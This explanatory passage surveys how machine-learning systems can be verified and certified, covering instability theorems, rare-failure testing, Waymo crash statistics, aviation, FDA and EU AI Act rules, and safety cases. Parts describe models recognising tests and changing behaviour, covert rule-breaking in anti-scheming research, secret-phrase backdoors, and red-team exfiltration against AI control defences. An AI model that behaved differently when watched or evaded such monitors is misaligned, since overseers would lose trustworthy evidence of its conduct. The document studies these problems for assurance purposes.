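Ordinary accuracy and stability can come apart completely. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, prove that for a large family of distributions, some network f has the following properties. It classifies all M training and test points correctly. Yet for any q between 0 and 1/2, with probability at least 1 − exp(−2q²M), there are at least (1/2 − q)M points x (rounded down) at which f is unstable, meaning that an arbitrarily small change ζ gives

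| f(x) − f(x + ζ) | = 1.

A point is unstable if the change flips the network's answer. With 10,000 points and q = 0.05, at least 4,500 are unstable for f, except with probability e^(−50). A second network f̃ with the same architecture also makes no errors on the same data, but it is stable at every point. The weights and biases of f and f̃ can be as close together as we like.

The construction uses a cube in n dimensions whose corners all lie at distance 1 from the centre. Half the probability is on the corners, which have label 1. The other half is elsewhere on the sphere through the corners, some distance away from them, and has label 0. The network f outputs 1 inside the cube and on its surface, and 0 outside. It classifies every point correctly, but every point with label 1 lies exactly on its decision boundary. Only one in 2ⁿ directions from a corner leads into the cube, so almost any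 tiny step from a corner changes the output. Hoeffding's inequality shows that nearly half the sample is likely to have label 1. The stable network f̃ uses a slightly larger cube.

The closeness of the weights is less striking than it sounds, because rescaling can produce it. The final layer uses only the sign of its input, so multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by a tiny number κ shrinks the difference between the two networks' weights but leaves both classifiers unchanged. In the ReLU version, each bias in f̃ is larger than the corresponding bias in f by the same percentage whatever the value of κ. The rescaling does show that a penalty on large weights can't be relied on to tell the stable network from the unstable one.

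The theorem proves that an unstable network with no errors exists, but not that training would find it. The loss in the theorem depends only on the final answers, 0 or 1. Engineers usually minimise cross-entropy, which also rewards a clear margin between the classes, so training would have some tendency to move the boundary away from the data. An engineer could also detect the theorem's instability easily by adding faint noise to a few points, because in 100 dimensions almost every tiny random perturbation flips f's answer at a corner. Ordinary image classifiers usually withstand faint random noise but fail on perturbations computed to fool them.

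Such failures are common in practice, and researchers have known about them since 2013. The theorem therefore supports a modest conclusion about ordinary data, which is that low error on training and test data does not establish stability. The company has to check stability separately.

The theorem also shows that, for some distributions, a network can pass the stability check on all the data and still be unstable on a future case with probability k/2ⁿ⁺¹, where n is the number of dimensions and k is the number of corners moved onto the network's boundary. With 20 dimensions and k = 1, the probability is about one in two million, and a sample of 10,000 points has a 99.5% chance of containing no unstable case. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that minimising the risk would take a data set that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. That is true if the company must rule out such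 small probabilities. If it can tolerate instability on 0.03% of cases, 10,000 independent points that all pass the check give about 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) constructs a different pair of models. One ignores an input feature and the other responds to it strongly, but the feature is always zero in the data used for certification. The two models therefore have identical accuracy, calibration and coverage on those data. After release, the feature becomes nonzero and the second model fails. A filter that can be switched off by a secret phrase would behave like the second model. The theorem shows that such a pair can exist, but it does not show that deployed models usually have a hidden dependence of this kind.

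Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting the problem before release requires looking at the model's structure. They list certified robustness among the methods that can't detect it, but this seems too broad. A verifier works from the weights, so it could find the difference if the region it checks included inputs where the feature is active.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 shows that no learning method is better than another on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible labellings. For example, suppose ten messages did not appear in the training data, and all 1,024 ways of labelling them safe or unsafe are equally likely. Any filter, however it was trained, will mislabel five of them on average.

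The theorem shows that no method learns well in every possible world. It leaves open whether a method learns well in our world, where messages that resemble each other tend to have the same label. The certificate for one fixed filter also remains valid, because Hoeffding's inequality holds under every labelling. Under most labellings, the test would show an error rate near 50%.

### Rice's theorem

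Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. One such property is "never outputs weapons instructions". For any program A, an engineer can write a program B that runs A silently and, if A finishes, outputs weapons instructions. B has the property exactly when A runs forever. A perfect checker for the property could therefore determine whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

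Rice's theorem does not prevent us from proving properties of one fixed network. A network of fixed size always finishes running, and if its inputs are lists of 32-bit numbers, there are finitely many of them. Someone could in principle check them all, and verifiers can often avoid checking each one separately. The practical obstacle is the amount of computing that verification takes.

The theorem covers agents that run a model in a loop with unlimited memory, but their makers don't need a checker that works for every program. They can use one that sometimes returns "not proved" and release only the agents it approves. Such a checker may reject safe agents, so the makers would have to design agents that it can prove safe.

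### Systems that no algorithm can learn

Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024), in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, prove limits on learning how a system changes over time. *Nature Communications* published the work in 2026. It concerns Koopman operators, which describe complicated motion in a linear way. If a system moves from state x to state F(x), the operator K turns any measurement g into a new one:

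(Kg)(x) = g(F(x)).

The operator K maps a measurement of the system to its value one step later. The system's update rule F may be highly nonlinear, but K is linear, because the future value of a sum of two measurements is the sum of their future values. The spectrum of K contains the system's frequencies and rates of growth or decay, and researchers try to learn it from data.

Colbrook and colleagues construct systems for which no sequence of learning algorithms, even randomized ones with unlimited data, can solve this kind of problem. According to the University of Cambridge's account, the best possible success rate in such cases is 50%, and algorithms fail for two main reasons. They may be unable to tell when they have seen enough data, or the patterns may be hidden or hard to distinguish.

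To illustrate the first reason, suppose a wheel is either still or turning extremely slowly, and an algorithm receives increasingly precise measurements of its position. The algorithm can answer "still" until it detects movement, then switch to "turning". Its answer will eventually be right and stay right, but if the wheel is still, the algorithm can never determine that its answer is final. Colbrook's classification ranks problems by how many successive steps of this kind they need.

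The result rules out a universal method for learning these properties and undermines the assumption that more data will always help, but it leaves open whether a particular system is learnable. The researchers also developed an algorithm with error bounds for systems that meet suitable conditions, and used an ordinary laptop to apply it to more than 40 years of Arctic sea-ice data. The result also doesn't prevent engineers from verifying one fixed network, since they already have its weights. The university suggests that the same instability may explain why chatbots make things up, but that is an analogy, because the theorem concerns dynamical systems and their spectra.

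### Proofs about a system in its world

Even a complete proof about a network describes only how its outputs depend on its inputs. A company that lets an AI system run a power station wants to know what will happen to the power station. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a framework for such guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
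- a safety specification, which states which outcomes are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof may be probabilistic. For example, it might show that the chance of a harmful outcome in the world model is at most one in a million.

Verifiers can already produce small proofs of this kind. For one competition benchmark, researchers trained a small network to imitate a flying drone's motion and joined it to the drone's controller, so the verifier could treat both as a single network. The task was to prove that the controller keeps the simulated drone stable. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 properties and found counterexamples to the rest. In another benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, and a second network generates the camera images from the aircraft's position, its heading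 and two numbers that stand for the surroundings. The verifier proved 59 of 60 properties. These proofs cover every image that the generator can produce within the stated limits, but a real runway in fog might not resemble any of those images.

This is the main objection to the framework. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns mathematical symbols, and that nobody has models of people, biology or society accurate enough for proofs about them to say much about the world. Total variation distance, which also measured the effect of changing data on coverage, shows how much the accuracy of the model matters. If ε is the proven chance of harm in the world model, and D is the distance between the model's distribution of outcomes and the real one, then

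real chance of harm ≤ ε + D.

Suppose ε is one in a million, and at each step the model's predictions differ from reality by at most 0.00001 in total variation. Over 1,000 steps, D can reach 0.01. The guaranteed limit is then about 1%, almost all of which comes from the world model. Proving an ε of one in a billion would not noticeably lower that limit. To measure D, the company needs real-world data, which brings back sampling error and distribution shift.

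Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the world model. One of their answers is to use a cautious model, which contains a range of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction. A model of a lorry's brakes could allow any stopping distance between 40 and 80 metres, and the proof would have to cover all of them. This helps if the lorry's real stopping distance lies within the range, and engineers can often justify a range more easily than an exact figure. But wider ranges make safety harder to prove, and a model can still omit something, as the models of adaptive control omitted the delay in a machine's response.

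Another answer is to monitor the model during use. If observations fall outside what the model allows, the system hands control to a simpler backup that engineers have already verified. This protects against errors that show up before they do harm, provided the backup can still bring the situation under control. It works better for a power station, which operators can shut down, than for an AI system that gives advice to millions of people.

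In a 2025 reply to critics, Nora Ammann added that the approach does not promise certainty about the world, and that engineers already depend on imperfect models. This answer is fair for machines whose physics is well understood, but much less persuasive for the message filter, where the specification would have to define what counts as a threat and the world model would have to predict how people respond to being blocked.

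The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. The original plan had three strands: a shared mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs; AI systems that help experts write them; and trials in areas such as energy. By the end of 2025, ARIA appears to have dropped the planned second phase of the AI strand and shifted its effort towards the shared language and tools, partly because commercial models were improving quickly at mathematics and programming. Better AI models could make proofs and world models much easier to write, but someone would still have to check that the world models match reality.

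## How much testing does a rare failure require?

When nobody can model a system's surroundings well enough for a proof, engineers can run the system many times and count its failures. If failures are rare, the best result they can usually hope for is a test with no failures.

Suppose the messaging company wants to show that its filter misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 threats. If the true miss rate is p or higher, the probability that the filter catches n independent threats in a row is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−pn). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the number of trials needed for 95% confidence:

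n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

For p = 1/10,000, the filter must catch about 30,000 threats without a miss. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 150 million, because its margin doesn't shrink when errors are rare. If 1% of messages are threats, moderators would have to label about three million messages to find 30,000 threats.

A good filter can still fail this test. One that misses 1 in 20,000 threats, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of catching all 30,000. The company could instead plan a test that allows one miss, but it would need about 47,000 threats. It has to choose between these plans in advance, since extending the test after a miss gives a bad filter a second chance to pass.

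### One failure per billion hours

The target for some safety-critical software is less than one failure per billion hours. By the same formula, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of operation. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 34 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered whether engineers could avoid such long tests by extrapolating. The failure rate tends to fall as programmers find and remove bugs, and a curve fitted to past rates predicts the next one. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs, but reaching the target would have meant removing 23. For the six programs that Butler and Finelli examined, the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000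 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise warned that dependability requirements are often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art. They observed that software in the most critical roles usually has not been rigorously shown to meet those requirements.

### What 271 million driverless miles can show

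Road deaths are rare enough per mile to cause the same difficulty. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

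Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
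| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

Chance cannot explain these differences. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, but were in about three. They also had fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (7 instead of an expected 93) and cyclists (9 instead of 65). The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, at 48%.

We can't yet tell from the data whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even with no deaths over that distance, we would fall just short of 95% confidence that their death rate is lower. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and doesn't report them separately. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, because it includes motorways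 and rural roads.

The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones, so the results don't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo adjusts the human crash rates for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It also has to estimate how many injury crashes people never report to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version of the comparison at 56.7 million miles, and Waymo says its current figures use the same methods. Nobody can make this comparison for other companies, according to the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's article *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles.

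### Carrying evidence across an update

Waymo's total combines miles driven by many software releases. That is reasonable for measuring the technology's overall effect, but it doesn't establish a crash rate for the current release. The 3/p rule doesn't connect a retrained version's failure rate to the old one's.

An assessor who wants to use the old miles must therefore assume something about how the versions are related. In Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a prior, here a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. When a test has no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors could justify a complete one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that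 the death rate is at most ε. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits this belief.

Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that the company wants to rule out. The least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p, where a dangerous car is hardest to detect. After n miles without a death, Bayes' rule gives

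confidence that the rate is at most p = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / ( θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ).

If p is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it, a company with initial confidence θ = 90% needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence, instead of 275 million. With θ = 10%, it needs 476 million. The initial confidence must come from evidence other than the road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

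Now suppose version A has driven those 69 million miles, and the assessor is 99% confident that a new version, B, is at least as safe. The least favourable prior then has three parts:

- an 89% chance that both versions have a death rate of ε;
- a 10% chance that both have a rate just above p;
- a 1% chance that A is almost perfect and B has a rate just above p.

A's record is evidence against the possibility that both versions are dangerous, but not against the possibility that A is safe and B is dangerous. B must therefore drive about 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% confident that B is at least as safe as A, B must drive about 170 million miles without one.

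That is more than the 69 million miles A needed from scratch, but A's assessment began with 90% confidence that A met the strict target ε, and the assessor has no such direct belief about B. An extremely long perfect record for A can even increase the miles B needs, because it makes the combination of an almost perfect A and a dangerous B more plausible.

The same approach can handle a change of surroundings. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car tested in winter, then used in summer, when bad conditions are less common. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. Old evidence can also support a gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in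 which a company starts with a limited deployment and expands it as safe operation accumulates.

These calculations treat miles as independent, but repeated trips along the same road are not. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops this assumption and finds that, after some failures, confidence in a low failure rate can eventually approach certainty. This is likely because failures, unlike a perfect record, help show how strongly one mile's result depends on the last.

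### Extrapolating from near misses

The 3/p rule counts every success the same, whether the system nearly failed or was never close to failing. Because a language model's answers involve chance, engineers can measure how close it came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. For example, if a model complies with a request for a dangerous recipe once in 10,000 attempts on average, that request's elicitation probability for compliance is 1 in 10,000.

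Their method estimates this probability q for each test query and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line forecasts the score of the worst query in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, shows that the tails of many distributions approximately follow such a line.

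Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% begins at a one-in-a-million probability of producing the behaviour, and the top 0.1% at one in 10,000. If q is this probability, −ln q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a reduction of a third, when the queries become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, two more tenfold steps reduce −ln q to 4.1, or a probability of 1.7%. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although no query in the test came close to that rate.

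Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to predict the worst query's probability of producing the behaviour among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing one particular harmful sentence, whose probability the researchers could calculate without sampling answers. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

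By comparison, 900 queries without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.33%, which allows up to 300 failures in 90,000 queries. Extrapolation can be much more informative, but it is a forecast rather than a guarantee. It has no confidence level and depends on just ten queries, which may not be extreme enough to show the shape of the tail. If a secret phrase switches off a model's safeguards, the elicitation probabilities of ordinary queries won't reveal it. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas widely used models answer billions of queries a day.

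### Attackers choose their inputs

Both the 3/p rule and tail extrapolation assume that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues generated their harmful requests in advance, but they note that real adversaries may adapt to the model's answers.

Suppose the messaging company's filter really does miss only 1 in 10,000 threats. Someone who automatically sends 10,000 random threats has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts, and can then reuse the version that worked.

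The company can partly restore the sampling argument by counting a whole attack as one trial. If it gives 300 testers a week each and none gets a threat through, the 3/p rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the success rate of attackers drawn from the same population. But real attackers are not independent, because once one publishes a successful method, thousands of others can copy it.

### Models that recognise a test

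A language model can also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. The test then doesn't measure how the model behaves in ordinary use, even if the test questions closely resemble real ones.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. During an experimental training run, the share of test cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found that models' awareness of being evaluated affected the results. Increasing it reduced covert rule-breaking, and decreasing it had the opposite effect.

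If a model can recognise some tests, how much this weakens a guarantee depends on which ones it recognises. Suppose a model passes 30,000 tests but recognises a random 20% of them, and always behaves well when it does. The other 24,000 still count, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8,000. But if the recognised 20% includes every test in which the model had a chance to do serious harm, the results give no evidence about how it would behave in such situations in real use, however many tests it passed.

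Evaluators also cannot solve the problem by discarding the tests in which the model mentions being tested. The model may recognise other tests without mentioning it, and the remaining tests are no longer a random sample. Building tests from past conversations with users should make them harder to recognise, but this is less practical for dangerous situations that have rarely or never occurred.

The problem had begun to limit outside testing by early 2026. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published that February, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

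## What do regulators and AI laboratories accept as grounds for confidence?

A regulator has to approve or refuse an application for a new cockpit system or medical device, whereas an outside evaluator such as Apollo can decline to give a verdict. Applicants therefore need to know in advance what evidence the regulator will accept.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation authorities approve conventional software largely by checking how its developers made it. The developers write down requirements, derive the code from them, and show which requirement each piece of code serves. Nobody can do this for the weights of a neural network, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute called learning assurance. Developers must show that they found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the model generalises well enough.

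The developer first defines the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system will operate, such as weather, altitude and type of runway. It then collects data and shows that they cover this domain. The developer trains and tests the model, converts it to run on the aircraft's computer, and tests it again because the conversion can change the model's outputs.

EASA worked out much of this with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds camera systems for pilots. Their joint 2020 report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, examined generalisation bounds as a way to support claims about performance in flight with results from development. Its example was a network that finds the runway during landing. A second report, in 2021, used one that spots other aircraft. In later guidance, EASA asks applicants to state a generalisation bound and check it on the test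 set, but acknowledges that for large networks the bounds may be very loose unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. The useful evidence is therefore likely to come from held-out data.

Testing on held-out data can't show that a network meets aviation's strictest targets either. If a network makes no errors on a million independent images, its error rate is below about three in a million, at 95% confidence. For a camera that takes ten images a second, that limit still permits one wrong answer about every nine hours. A failure that could destroy an airliner must be rarer than once in a billion flight hours. The developer can require several images in a row to agree before the system acts. Three wrong answers in a row would almost never happen if errors were independent, but low sun on a runway affects every image for several seconds and can make them all wrong.

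EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that stay frozen after approval, which excludes learning in operation. An aircraft may record new images for later training, but the retrained network is a new model, and the developer must get the change approved. This kind of approval therefore does not rely on regret bounds or self-adjusting thresholds.

In November 2025 EASA proposed to turn its guidance into formal specifications. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the consultation lasted three months and covered AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works with a person as part of a team (Level 2). This first proposal is a generic framework. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the framework to the rules for each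 branch of aviation. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a more detailed joint standard for the development process, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft when EASA published its first proposal.

### Medical devices with a plan for change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows the maker of a medical device to update its model without a new application, provided the FDA has already authorised a plan for the update. Congress wrote these predetermined change control plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI two years later. A plan has three parts:

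- a description of each change the maker intends, such as retraining on scans from another manufacturer's machine;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, with the results it must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, and only a small minority have such a plan. It accepted some plans before the law existed, including one for Caption Guidance, which it authorised in February 2020. This software tells a nurse how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. In the main study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience each scanned 30 patients. A panel of specialists found the pictures good enough to judge the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 237 of the 240 patients. If the scans are independent,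 the failure rate is at most 3.2%, at 95% confidence, by the exact binomial calculation. They may not be independent, because a nurse who misunderstands the instructions could spoil many of her 30 scans.

Suppose the maker retrains this software on more scans, and its plan requires 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. The maker freezes the new version and tests it on 240 new patients. The new version passes if it fails on no more than six. The maker can then record the change, revise the instructions for users and release the update. With seven or more failures, the maker has to keep the old version or apply to the FDA in the usual way. A version that guided scans of the lungs would need a new application however well it did, because the plan can't change what the device is for.

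The binomial calculation rests on a theorem, the count of failures is a measurement, and the 5% limit and the choice of patients are judgements. The maker and the FDA settle those judgements before seeing the results, so the maker cannot lower the standard to suit a disappointing update. The maker also proposes the statistical method, and the protocol would be a good place for an error budget shared across updates.

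### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies to a much wider range of systems. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it serves one of a list of purposes such as choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires providers to test the systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance.

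The Act gives no numbers for any of this and doesn't require a confidence level. A provider could declare an error rate of 5% after testing either 100 cases or 100,000, although a test of 100 can't rule out a true rate of 10%. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the missing detail, but their work has run late.

For systems that go on learning after release, Article 15 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The messaging company could easily create such a loop by having moderators check only the messages that the filter flags and treating all others as safe when it retrains the filter. If people send 100 threats of a new kind and the filter catches 60, the other 40 enter the training data with the label "safe", and the next version learns to let such threats through.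 The company can break the loop by having moderators also check a random sample of unflagged messages, which gives it an unbiased estimate of how many threats the filter misses. Article 15 requires some remedy but doesn't specify how well it has to work.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This is similar to the FDA's plans, but the FDA reviews a plan before anyone can use it. For most of the purposes listed in the Act, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it may be the only one to judge its plan before release.

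None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed purposes and in August 2027 for regulated products, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Aviation comes under the Act indirectly, through EASA's own rules. EASA describes its 2025 proposal as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and in slides from November 2025 it repeats the Act's concern about outputs that "influence inputs for future operations".

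### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A test result is a reason to approve a system only when combined with other facts, such as where the test cases came from. Engineers in safety-critical industries present the result and these facts in an assurance case, called a safety case when the claim is about safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. A good case also records the doubts that could defeat it and how the engineers answered them.

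The messaging company might claim that its filter will miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 threats over the next three months. The table breaks the argument into steps.

| Step | Grounds |
|---|---|
| The filter caught all 3,000 threats in the test | Measurement |
| A filter that missed 1 in 1,000 or more would have at most a 5% chance of doing so | Theorem |
| Moderators found and labelled the threats correctly | Measurement, if others check a sample |
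| The company released the same filter that it tested | Measurement |
| Threats over the next three months will resemble those in the test | Judgement |
| Missing 1 in 1,000 is acceptable | Judgement |

The fifth step is open to doubt because people may change their wording once the filter blocks them. The company can partly address this by monitoring the filter with fresh labels and withdrawing it after an alarm. Its claim must then allow for the threats that get through before the alarm, and the company must show that somebody will act on the alarm.

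In *Assurance of AI Systems*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) doubt that evidence of this kind can ever be enough for a learned system in a critical role. They use "assurance" for cases where failures must be very rare, such as at most one in a million demands. Testing alone can't show that a system meets the strictest targets, as the 3/p rule shows. For conventional systems, engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what could go wrong, and how the design prevents it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, and call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

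### Guards around a learned part

Their alternative is to trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that can stop it from doing harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, give the example of automatic emergency braking. A radar detects an obstacle, and a control law based on the physics of the car decides when to brake. Engineers can give strong assurance for this system within a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph, whatever the self-driving software does.

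A simple guard can be crude. Suppose the self-driving software correctly recognises an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard, which might cause a collision from behind. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a third system between the two, which also uses machine learning but builds a different picture of the road and changes lanes early as a precaution. This middle system only has to make emergency braking less frequent, so nobody has to prove that it is safe.

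This approach can greatly reduce testing. Suppose the main software fails to avoid 1 in 1,000 obstacles and the emergency brake also misses 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the car hits one obstacle in a million. Testing the whole car to support that figure would take about three million obstacles without a collision, but testing each part to support its own figure takes only about 3,000 without a failure. This reduction depends on independence. If 1 in 10,000 obstacles appears in heavy spray that blinds both systems, the car hits at least 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate expected under independence. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that combining different systems generally improves reliability, but they say it is hard to demonstrate the benefit in a particular case or to estimate its size.

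Language models are harder still to guard. Their makers don't know what people will use them for, so they can't list the specific hazards that a guard should prevent. Guards work best where a conventional program can check the output, for example by verifying a proof that the model has written. Bloomfield and Rushby also claim that language models have no model of the world and are "therefore completely unpredictable", but this is too strong, because Jones and colleagues could often roughly forecast rare harmful behaviour. Such forecasts still provide far less assurance than a braking system needs.

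### Safety cases for frontier models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, should write safety cases explaining why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models, have helped write several outlines of what a safety case might contain.

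The simplest outline relies on the model being unable to cause some serious harm. The developer lists the ways a model could cause the harm, finds tasks that are easier than causing it, and shows that the model fails at them. However, the list may omit a route to the harm, and the tests may not reveal everything the model can do. The argument also stops working once the model is capable enough to do the tasks.

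*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues at AISI and Redwood Research, considers a model that could cause harm if it tried. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, has the model try to smuggle data out past the developer's defences. The developer then has to argue that the red team got the model to attack as well as it can, that the defences will work at least as well in real use, and that it has extrapolated cautiously from the test to real use. The developer measures only the results of the exercise and relies mainly on judgement for the other steps, although it can collect evidence for each of them.

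One outline from AISI does use theorems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer trains the system by having two copies argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. The safety case depends on four claims.

1. Training has made the system good at debate. This is a matter of measurement.
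2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest. In idealised settings, theorems show that a judge with limited computing power can reach the right answer on problems far too hard to solve alone, if both sides argue perfectly. That real judges and trained models are close enough to this ideal is a judgement.
3. The system won't become much less honest in use. Here the developer goes on training the system, as in online learning. The argument also assumes that training explores enough to find and correct dishonest strategies, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.
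4. The setting can tolerate some errors. This is a judgement about the work, since one false result among thousands may do little harm in research, while a single act of sabotage elsewhere could be irreversible.

These outlines are for hypothetical systems, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives guidelines for a real training process. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complex behaviour.

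According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines cover a model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should penalise attempts to exploit the training environment and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They should have earlier versions of the model attack the sandbox, the sealed environment in which training runs, to find gaps. They should also keep tamper-proof records of each agent's actions and use a live monitor to pause a run before it does harm. The guidelines don't cover deployment inside or outside the company.

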